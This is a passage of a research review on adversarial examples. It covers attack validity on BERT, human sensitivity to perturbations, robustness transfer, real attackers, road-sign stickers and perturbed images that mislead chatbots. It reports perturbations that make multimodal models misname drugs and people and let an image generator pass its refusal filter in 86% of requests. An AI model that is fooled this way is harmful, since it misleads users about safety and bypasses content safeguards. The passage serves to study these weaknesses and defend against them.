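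More than 5% to 15% of the original attacks may have been valid, because the strict rules probably also rejected some changes that people would have accepted. The attack could only swap single words, so a good paraphrase might have succeeded where it failed. The low figures are evidence that BERT resisted this type of attack fairly well, as Morris and colleagues concluded, but not that it would resist every rewording that keeps the meaning.

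Looser rules can also make an attack look better than its rivals. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack because it accepted worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same rules on the film-review sentences, GeneticAttack's method succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

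The software that checks the meaning can also be fooled. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) describes a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. From "Two bearded men sit side by side", the model correctly inferred that two men are sitting down. An attack changed the second sentence to say that two women are standing down, and the model correctly answered that this contradicted the first. But the checker rated the two versions of the second sentence as similar, so a standard attack would have recorded an error by the model. Morris also attacked two such checkers by swapping words for their opposites, and found that they were fooled less than half as often as the models they were meant to help test. Most successful attacks may therefore expose real errors, but an automatic check can't establish whether any particular one does.

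### Can adversarial images mislead people?

If perturbations affect people as well as networks, they are less likely to be quirks of a network. But an image that misled people would no longer have a clear right answer, since the right answer is usually defined as what people see in the image.

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations affect people by showing 38 people images for only 63 to 71 milliseconds each. They built the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network an extra layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 255, which is large enough to see. After each image, the person had to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

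In some trials neither answer was right. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane with a perturbation designed to make networks label it a dog. People chose the perturbation's target answer significantly more than half the time. In other trials one answer was right, and people made more mistakes on attacked images than on unaltered ones. To check that the perturbation hadn't simply made the picture harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also added the same perturbation upside down. Most people did worse with the perturbation the right way up, including 22 of the 35 who sorted cats from dogs.

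The effect was modest. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reports that people's accuracy fell by less than 10%. The same kind of image fooled two networks 57% to 89% of the time, though neither network had been used to make it. With no time limit, people generally saw the original object, so the labels were still valid and the networks were wrong. The experiment shows that perturbations can influence people's judgments when they are hurried, but not that they change what people see when they look properly.

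In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people as long as they liked to answer. In most of the experiments, they told people that a machine had labelled some images and asked them to guess its labels. One experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When people chose between the network's label and one random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance.

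That 88% is the share of people who agreed with the network, not the share of answers that did. Someone guessing at random would match the network on one image in 48, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who had exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing. They reanalysed the data and found that people had matched the network on about 10% of the images. That is well above the 2% expected from guessing, but nobody matched it on even half of the images.

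Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude clues such as colour to rule out unlikely labels, so they replaced the random alternatives with labels that fitted the same clues. For a pattern containing a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled a volcano, the new alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with the closer ones, where guessing would give 25%. The closer alternatives were chosen to be difficult, so the lower figure isn't a typical level of agreement. But the network could have chosen any of these alternatives too, and it still gave its own label more than 99% confidence. When Dujmović and colleagues made new images that looked like television static, people agreed with the networks no more often than chance.

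Zhou and Firestone distinguished between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Choosing a label from a fixed list can't show this difference, whether the choice is made by a network or by the people in these experiments. The right answer for the abstract patterns is "none of these", so the network's mistake is its near-certainty that a pattern shows a particular object.

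Later experiments used much smaller changes. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) summarises this work, which the two published with Veerabadran and other colleagues in 2023. The researchers altered a photograph of a vase of flowers in two ways, so that a network labelled one version a cat and the other a truck. They showed people both versions and asked which was more like a cat. People chose the "cat" version reliably more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two of the 255 brightness steps, though they typically felt that their choice was arbitrary.

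A bias of this kind is far from misperception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose the "cat" version in 52% of 10,000 independent choices. Guessing would give 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so a result four standard deviations higher is very unlikely to be luck. But people would also average 52% if the perturbation decided their answer in only 4% of trials and they guessed in the rest. People are also asked to compare two images, and someone can pick the more cat-like of two vases without thinking that either is a cat. Elsayed and Mozer stress that people still see the original object clearly.

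The experiments support the idea that people and networks share a weak sensitivity to the same patterns, since a pattern couldn't bias people towards "cat" if their vision didn't respond to it at all. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that some perturbations contain real patterns from the data. The experiments don't show that people and networks recognise objects in the same way.

The strongest agreement between people and a model comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images. On about 280 of them, most raters gave the same answer as the network instead of the original label, even though the raters weren't limited to a brief glimpse or a choice between two labels. Because people agreed with the network, these images are not evidence that it made a mistake.

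## Whether weakness on unrealistic inputs predicts weakness on realistic ones

A model's mistake on an altered input may be a poor guide to how it will perform in use, even when the alteration doesn't change the right answer. Some researchers have compared many models to see whether those that do better on artificial inputs also do better on natural ones. Others have trained models on unrealistic attacks and tested them against realistic attacks or ordinary image damage. In these tests, the training has given anywhere from complete protection to none.

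A connection between the two weaknesses would be useful because unrealistic attacks take much less time to run. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed several attacks in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Against a malware detector, an unrealistic attack took 0.002 seconds per example and a realistic one took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, generating 1,500 training examples would take 3 seconds with the first attack and almost 19 hours with the second.

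### Changing the numbers or changing the file

A malware detector often reads features, which are numbers that other software calculates from a program, such as how many outside functions it uses. A feature-space attack changes these numbers directly, while a problem-space attack changes the program itself (or the text or network traffic). The software then calculates new features from the changed input.

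For digital photographs the difference hardly matters, because the pixel values are both the picture and what the model reads. It matters elsewhere because many lists of numbers describe nothing that could exist. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a detector for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Three of its features must satisfy:

total bytes = connections × bytes per connection

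Suppose a computer makes 10 connections of 300 bytes each, or 3,000 bytes in total. An attack that changes only the total, to 3,500, might fool the detector, but no real traffic has those features. If the attack also raises the bytes per connection to 350, the total again equals the number of connections times the bytes per connection. An attack that obeys such rules is called a constrained feature-space attack.

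Feature values that obey the rules may still not be feasible, because the rules may be incomplete. The attacker also has to find a program or a stream of traffic that produces those values, and usually can't work backwards from the values to one. A problem-space attack starts from a real program, so its output is feasible as long as the altered program still works. Checking that it works takes time, and the attacker can't use gradients to find which change to the program would help most.

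### Text, botnets and malware

For each task, Dyrmishi and colleagues took an ordinary model and versions trained on either unrealistic or realistic adversarial examples, and compared how well they all withstood realistic attacks.

The text models were versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to classify film reviews, tweets and news. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes single characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", for example. The realistic attack used in training, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. The figures below are robust accuracy against PWWS, another synonym attack, which none of the models had trained on.

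| Texts | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Tweets, offensive or not | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| AG News | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

Training on misspellings produced 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms did. Using four times as many misspelled examples did not close the gap.

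It is debatable whether DeepWordBug or TextFooler is the more realistic attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues called DeepWordBug unrealistic partly because a spelling checker filtered out 87.4% of its successful examples, compared with 7.31% of TextFooler's. But real spammers misspell words, and a spelling checker stops them only if the target uses one. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler often changes the meaning of a text, so some of its successes may not be errors by the model. Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence about whether resistance to misspellings carries over to synonyms than about realism.

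In the botnet experiment, the unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent, and none of its examples satisfied the constraints of real traffic. The realistic attack was FENCE, a constrained feature-space attack that adjusts related features together. On data from the Neris botnet, the ordinary detector had a robust accuracy of 0% against FENCE, and training on either attack raised it to 100%. For the Rbot and Virut botnets, training on either attack raised robust accuracy against FENCE from 84.85% and 70.84%, respectively, to 100%.

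Training on the unrealistic attack also reduced ordinary performance less than training on the realistic one. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured this by the chance that the detector finds a random piece of botnet traffic more suspicious than a random piece of normal traffic, where guessing gives 50%. For Virut, the score fell from 79.96% to 78.75% after training on the unrealistic attack, and to 71.91% after training on the realistic one. The ordinary Rbot detector scored only 63.52%, so a robust accuracy of 100% on Rbot is less impressive than it sounds.

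The malware detector was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The realistic attack, AIMED, altered Windows programs and ran each new version in isolation to check that it still worked. The unrealistic attacks were projected gradient descent and two versions of a search method called MoEvA2, one of which was constrained by rules the researchers had written for the features.

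| Attack used in training | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|
| None | 76.25% |
| Projected gradient descent | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 95.24% |

Training on examples from the best unrealistic attack improved robust accuracy by 0.58 percentage points, or about six of the 1,069 programs in the test. Raising the number of training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Training on examples from the second version of MoEvA2 didn't help, even though all of them satisfied the rules.

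Projected gradient descent needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran it on a separate neural network. The examples it produced may therefore have been a poor match for the random forest detector. That doesn't explain why MoEvA2, which needs no gradients, also failed.

### Whether the attacks push the same way

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the different results mainly by the direction and distance that each attack moves an input. For direction, they used the cosine similarity between the changes made by the two attacks. For distance, they defined an attack's "aggressiveness" as:

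aggressiveness = distance from the original to the altered input / distance from the original to the nearest ordinary example of the target class

The nearest example has to be one that the model classifies correctly. For malware, it is the closest harmless program that the detector recognises as harmless.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic and realistic | Benefit of unrealistic training |
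|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90, 0.84 | Partial |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12, 0.49 | Complete |
| Malware (projected gradient descent) | 0.39 | 0.02, 42.26 | Almost none |

According to this explanation, the malware detector learned to resist small changes in one direction and was then tested on large changes in another. In the botnet experiment, by contrast, both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

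The two measures fit the malware result but don't explain why the benefit was complete for botnets and only partial for text. The attacks' directions were about equally similar in both cases, and the distances were closer for text. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that TextFooler's examples were more varied than DeepWordBug's, by 71.7% on their measure for positive film reviews. Variety may explain the difference, but with so few tasks and several properties to choose from, an explanation is easy to find afterwards. The malware distances also need checking. The published standard deviation for one version of MoEvA2 is 629.34 with an average of 0.02, which is impossible for a few thousand values that can't be negative.

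A simpler explanation for the botnet result is that, in training, projected gradient descent could make every change FENCE could, and many others. Both attacks had the same L2 budget, but FENCE also had to obey the rules. A detector that resisted every change within the budget would therefore resist FENCE's changes too. Training against projected gradient descent can't guarantee that much resistance, but we should expect it to give some protection against FENCE. AIMED, by contrast, moved programs much further than projected gradient descent did.

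The tests used only a few fixed attacks. A score of 100% against FENCE means that FENCE failed, but a botnet operator who knew about the defence might still evade detection by altering other features or making larger changes. In the botnet and malware experiments, the models trained on realistic examples were tested on the same attack used in training, which favours them. The malware detector's 95.24% might be much lower against someone who rewrites programs in a different way.

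### Natural changes in photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made a much larger comparison in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, testing 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. They called a distribution shift natural if it came from unmodified images and synthetic if someone had altered the images to test robustness. One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set.

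Like the relative mCE, Taori and colleagues' measure of robustness allows for a model's accuracy on ordinary images. They called it effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on the shifted images − accuracy expected from the model's ordinary score

The expected accuracy on the new images was estimated from 78 models without special robustness training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models scoring 75% on ordinary images typically score 63% on the new ones. A model that scores 75% on ordinary images and 65% on the new ones then has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points. A model that reaches 65% on the new images only because it is more accurate overall has no effective robustness.

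Among the models with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to Lp attacks. A linear relationship therefore explains about 6% of the variation for corruptions and 0.3% for attacks. For models without special training, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Ordinary accuracy would therefore have been a far better guide than performance under attack for choosing a classifier for new photographs of this kind.

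Video was an exception. Taori and colleagues tested models on video frames together with neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to a person, and scored each model on its worst answer. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models scored 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points higher than expected. But adversarial training had also lowered their ordinary accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were more consistent from frame to frame than the ordinary ones, but still less accurate on the worst frames, by 8.5 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other.

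Adversarially trained models did better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One scored 22.7 points higher than expected and 5.7 points higher than the same model without adversarial training. This may be because a painting keeps an object's shape but changes its fine texture, and adversarially trained networks rely less on texture.

Taori and colleagues considered adversarial examples a real security problem and did not want their results to discourage research on them. They concluded only that synthetic tests do not fully measure robustness. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) likewise rejects the idea that robustness is a single quantity like accuracy, and recommends testing on several datasets.

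### Noise, fog and the size of the budget

Studies seemed to disagree about whether adversarial training helps with image corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that it improved performance overall on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, especially those with fog or altered contrast.

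Whether adversarial training appears to help on corrupted images can depend on how a study averages its results. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77% to 81%. But mean corruption error (mCE), the main score used with ImageNet-C, got worse, rising from 100 to 108.

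Both figures come from the same network. The mCE here averages the ratios of its error rates to those of the ordinary network, instead of AlexNet's. With changed brightness, the error rate rose from the ordinary network's 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of about 2.55. With one kind of noise, it fell from 45.7% to 31.2%, a ratio of about 0.68. Across these two, the average error fell from 25.4% to 22.1%, but the average ratio rose from 1 to 1.62, because a ratio gives a lot of weight to new mistakes on images that used to be easy.

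Yin and colleagues traced the uneven results to the image frequencies that each corruption affects. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up fine detail. Noise contains more high-frequency change than natural images do, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies. The team's tests showed the shift that Gilmer and Hendrycks described, away from fine detail and towards broad patterns, which would help with noise and hurt with fog.

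Training on random noise with the same frequencies as fog reduced accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. If frequency were the whole explanation, this training should have helped. The frequency account is therefore more reliable for damage to fine detail than for damage to broad patterns.

The budget used in training also matters. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that earlier studies had mostly tested published models without adjusting the budget. They trained their own networks with different L∞ budgets. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a network with no adversarial training scored 74.6%, one trained with a budget of 1/255 scored 82.7%, and one trained with the usual 8/255 scored 73.8%. The larger budget reduced accuracy on uncorrupted images so much that the benefit disappeared.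 The network that best withstands attacks therefore did slightly worse on corrupted images than the one with no adversarial training.

The gain was also much smaller on larger images. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 47.7% with the best L∞ budget and to 48.4% with the best L2 budget. Other training data may improve accuracy on corrupted images more than adversarial examples do. Yin and colleagues found that training on a varied mix of ordinary image transformations gave 86% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, five points more than adversarial training.

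### Attacks left out of training

Resistance to one attack can be a poor predictor of resistance to another, even when both make changes that people barely notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested ImageNet-100 classifiers against five attacks. Two had L∞ and L2 limits, and the others bent the image slightly, changed its colours or altered its JPEG compression. A network trained on L∞ attacks kept 55.7% accuracy against them but only 3.7% against L2 attacks and 4.6% against bending. It withstood all five attacks on 0.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on L2 attacks.

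Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network on attacks limited by LPIPS distance instead of pixel distance. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to two images. To check it against human judgement, they showed people an original and an altered image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across the attacks, LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

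The new network withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of images, although it hadn't been trained on any of those attacks. LPIPS gives similar distances to changes that people find similarly noticeable, so one limit on LPIPS distance can cover several kinds of change. An Lp limit would have to be very large to cover the same changes.

The protected network's accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network, and the strongest attack within the LPIPS limit reduced it to 2.4%. All five test attacks were also subtle digital changes, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the network would be on a road sign with a sticker or a bag over it.

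### More recent vision-language models

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that work with both images and text. Several were versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Developers often use CLIP as the visual part of a larger model. Some of these versions, known as robust CLIP, were trained further to resist small perturbations.

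One test used 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word physically attached, for example on a sticker or a handwritten label. Robust CLIP got 31.6% right, less than standard CLIP. It also did worse on the unaltered photographs of ImageNet-A, where it got 34.17%. Training against one kind of attack had left the models easier to fool with another that takes almost no skill. But Jia and colleagues compared raw accuracy, and the robust versions often did worse on standard benchmarks too, so some of the gap may reflect lower accuracy in general, an effect that Taori and colleagues' method would have removed.

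Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) ran no attacks in *VLM-RobustBench*, but their results are a reason not to judge a test by how bad the pictures look. They tested 11 open-weight models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on 133 kinds and strengths of image damage. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, severe darkening reduced accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild "glass blur", which looks like frosted glass, reduced it by 8.1 points. Turning a picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest strength.

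The drop also depended on the task. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning more than perception. Much of the apparent robustness on MMMU-Pro came from questions that the models could answer without the pictures. Removing the pictures entirely lowered scores by an average of about 47 points on MMBench and 12 on MMMU-Pro. Inverting the colours therefore removed about 22% of the benefit of having a picture on MMBench and 12% on MMMU-Pro.

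### When an unrealistic test has been a good guide

Tests on unrealistic inputs have worked best when the realistic change was close to one they already covered. FENCE had to stay within a budget that projected gradient descent had explored, and neighbouring video frames differ by about as little as an image and its adversarial version. AIMED's rewritten programs and the misleading stickers, however, lay well outside what the models had trained on. In the malware experiment, obeying some of the real task's rules did not make up for this. ImageNet-R is a partial exception, because adversarial training still helped even though a painting is a large change.

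The test also has to give different scores to the models being compared. Undefended image classifiers nearly all score close to 0% under attacks with the usual budgets, so their scores can't predict which will make fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs. Among defended models, the loss of ordinary accuracy can still outweigh the gain in robustness, as it did on the video frames.

A developer can check for a connection with a small number of realistic examples. At the speed Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, AIMED would produce 100 altered programs in about 75 minutes. If training on unrealistic examples doesn't improve the detector's results on those 100, using more unrealistic examples probably won't either, since neither the text models nor the malware detector benefited from four times as many. If the results do improve, the developer has evidence of protection against AIMED, but would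 need examples from other realistic attacks to know whether the protection extends to them.

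## What real attackers do, and when an unnoticeable change matters

To test a model against realistic attacks, a developer needs to know what attackers do. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities gave one answer in the title of their 2022 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The standard attacks use gradients to work out which changes to an input will increase the model's loss. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to attack a real system.

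*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions. An intruder can't read the detector's parameters and usually can't send it test queries. The detector's features also depend on one another, as in the botnet example, so an intruder can't make many of the changes computed from a gradient. The paper considers simple changes the most practical attack because they require no knowledge of the model.

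An attacker can search for weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who tries random changes, keeps the best and repeats. Gradients make the search more efficient by showing which changes to try. Even if no real attacker has ever computed a gradient, some may still be optimising their inputs by trial and error.

### What practitioners report

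*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their systems. Only three described evasion, which means fooling a finished model with an altered input. One wrote about people who spam a system to improve their chances in a job search. The other two described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

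Two more of the 24 described tampering with training data. In one case, employees who felt threatened by automation had stalled or sabotaged the labelling. Another six described data breaches, four described attacks unrelated to machine learning, such as theft of computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

Another survey answer also seems to describe evasion, although the respondent gave it to a question about a different attack. Users had tested comments to learn what would trigger the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared what they learned to help others get past them, all without needing gradients or an unnoticeable change.

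Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant to their work mostly doubted that it was feasible or worthwhile. Eleven said attackers couldn't reach the model's inputs, ten that the attack didn't fit their use of machine learning, and seven that nobody would have enough reason to try. Respondents who worked in IT security rated evasion as more relevant than the others.

### What a lack of incidents can show

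None of the respondents clearly described an attack with an optimised perturbation. If they were a random sample of practitioners and would have noticed and reported every such attack, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.1% of practitioners had experienced one. If only one in ten affected practitioners would have noticed, the limit would rise to about 21%.

Many organisations probably would not notice an attack on their models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to such attacks. As the two reports about vehicles show, a misread image can look the same whether or not an attacker caused the error. Attacks designed to go unnoticed are also the least likely to appear in records. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that crude attacks happen than that subtle ones don't.

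Grosse and colleagues also recruited people through personal contacts and online communities, so their sample wasn't random. A survey from 2022 can't cover systems that came into use later.

Attackers also used simple methods in a more recent case. In late 2025, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make millions of sexualised deepfakes, mostly of women. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) attributes the deepfakes to prompting. The paper demonstrates attacks with perturbed images but still discusses their use by real attackers as a future possibility.

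### Stickers on road signs

Road signs are the best-known test of whether adversarial examples work outside a computer. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues published RP2, an attack that uses stickers to stop a neural network from recognising a sign. People can see the stickers, so the attack doesn't depend on an unnoticeable change, but it has to keep working as the car approaches and the sign looks larger.

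*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions. But success against one system doesn't show how other cars would respond.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE, on four recent car models from popular brands. All three attacks were designed to hide a sign from the car. The researchers built each attack on two publicly available detectors, one at a time, and relied on it transferring to the car's own recognition model. They drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 miles per hour, in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

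The study ran 30 tests, covering three attacks, two detectors and five combinations of car and sign, and repeated each test three times. The attack succeeded in every run of two tests and failed in every run of the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had also reported fooling a commercial car, but it failed against all four cars in this study.

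Wang and colleagues thought the cars' memory might be one major reason. To test this, they showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place.

| Car and sign | Does the car remember the sign? | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
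| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

To hide a sign from a car with a memory, the attack has to work during the whole approach. An attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there has to work only once. Wang and colleagues divided the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to register a sign. If f₁ is the attack's success rate in the first stretch, f₂ in the second and so on, then:

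chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3.1% and the chance of creating a false one is about 96.9%. A paper that reported the average over all stretches would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied the first formula to outdoor tests of printed signs, in which the attacker had full access to the detector. RP2 succeeded in 56.8% of video frames on average, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign from a car with a memory was 6.6%. For SIB, the figures were 87.1% and 45.1%.

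The formulas treat the stretches as independent, which they probably aren't. A sticker that fools a detector from 20 metres may also tend to fool it from 15, so hiding a sign may be easier than estimated.

Memory also doesn't explain the differences between the cars. All six tests failed on the one car without a memory, and the only two successes were against a car that had one. The attacks may have transferred poorly from the public detectors to the manufacturers' models.

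The low speed made the test harder for the attacker too, at least against cars with a memory. A car that detects a sign from 50 metres away takes about 22 seconds to reach it at 5 miles per hour, but about 4 seconds at 30. If registering a sign takes one second and the attack works 90% of the time in each second, the formula gives about a 10% chance of hiding the sign at 5 miles per hour and 66% at 30. The stickers might therefore work better in ordinary traffic than they did in the car park.

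The published success rates were a poor guide to how often these attacks would work on commercial cars. Someone who targeted the right car with the right sticker could still reliably hide a stop sign from it, but covering the sign would work on every car.

### When the viewer must not notice

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which an attacker would need a change that people can't see. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, by Jie Zhang and three colleagues, claims to have found one in how people use chatbots. Someone might ask a chatbot whether a news photograph is genuine, or whether the medicine in a picture is safe. The attacker perturbs the picture so that the model mistakes it for something else and answers as it normally would, but about the wrong thing. The person still sees the original picture and may trust the answer. If the picture looked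 strange, the person would have a reason to doubt it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on commercial and openly available models. In one experiment, they perturbed photographs of eight well-documented historical events, including the moon landing, and asked each model five times whether each was real. In another, they perturbed pictures of ten public figures to make the models mistake each person for each of the other nine, for a total of 90 pairings.

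| Model | Called the historical photograph fake | Failed to name the true person | Named the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Declined to identify people | Declined to identify people |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | Declined to identify people | Declined to identify people |
| Gemini | 100.0% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
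| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |

The Gemini results for the historical photographs come from Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview, and those for the public figures come from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The results for public figures are more convincing, because slightly changing the pixels in a picture of one person doesn't make it a picture of another. The results for historical photographs are harder to judge, because the photographs had been altered. One chatbot said the image "appears altered / synthetic", which is partly right about the file but wrong if it means that the event never happened. In a separate test, models correctly picked out the perturbed version of a picture when asked which one someone had manipulated. The 37.5% to 100% may therefore include some answers that responded to real traces of tampering, though even those would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether the event took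 place.

Some of the other demonstrations could lead to physical harm. Shown a perturbed picture of an acne drug known to cause severe birth defects, five of the six models identified it in every trial as something safe to take during pregnancy. Only Gemini recognised the drug and gave a warning. Grok recommended eating a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms, because it mistook it for an edible species.

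Other uses don't require anyone to overlook the change. An image generator refused every request to edit unaltered pictures of public figures, but accepted 86% of them when the pictures were perturbed. The person making the request knows about the perturbation and needs only a picture that still shows the public figure. An obvious pattern would work just as well if it got past the filter and didn't spoil the result.

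A dishonest seller falls between attackers who need their changes to go unnoticed and those who don't. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed a picture of a $50 watch, every model they tested recommended it over a $440 watch. Shoppers may never look closely at the picture, but it has to look ordinary enough that the seller can deny manipulating it if someone checks later.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues chose the original pictures and the intended mistakes by hand, though they also reported results over whole sets of pairings. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack. For the acne drug, they raised the limit on the perturbation from the usual 8/255 to 32/255, which is large enough to see. In the experiment with public figures, models almost never gave the attacker's chosen name at 4/255. Successful perturbations were sometimes visible even at 8/255, and the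 researchers didn't measure how many people noticed them.

A chatbot's answer can also reveal the attack if it names the wrong object. Grok mistook a picture of a common painkiller for an acne drug and warned against taking it during pregnancy. Its long explanation named the acne drug, but when the prompt asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the same wrong advice without naming the drug.

The attack also can't make a model say whatever the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues imagined an attacker who has complete control over what the model sees and wants it to announce that Elon Musk has died. If a user asks who died today, the model can check the news and won't name Musk. But if the user's picture shows a headline about a dead billionaire and the user asks only "who is it?", the model may name Musk, because the attacker has made it see his photograph instead of the headline. The user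 would then take the answer as confirmation that Musk has died.

Attackers can still do a lot within these limits. A false claim can do damage even if only some readers believe it, and an attacker can test pictures privately before posting one. If a defence stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker with 20 independent versions of a picture would have a 64% chance that at least one would work. The later attack on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 showed that newer models are still vulnerable.

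The attack on a chatbot's users is a good answer to the request for one plausible attacker who needs to hide the change. It doesn't show that attackers will choose this method over a false caption or an ordinary deepfake. They would gain an endorsement from a system that readers trust, and how useful that is depends on how many people ask chatbots to check pictures.

### A blind spot in Go programs

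In a board game, an attacker can only make legal moves, so any winning strategy is feasible. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained neural networks to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. The game ends when both players pass.

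A separate study from about the same time made KataGo play badly by adding two moves to the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because an attacker who could decide the opponent's moves could make it resign. Their own attackers played normal games and could run KataGo's network on any position to see what move it would suggest, but couldn't read its parameters or compute gradients through it.

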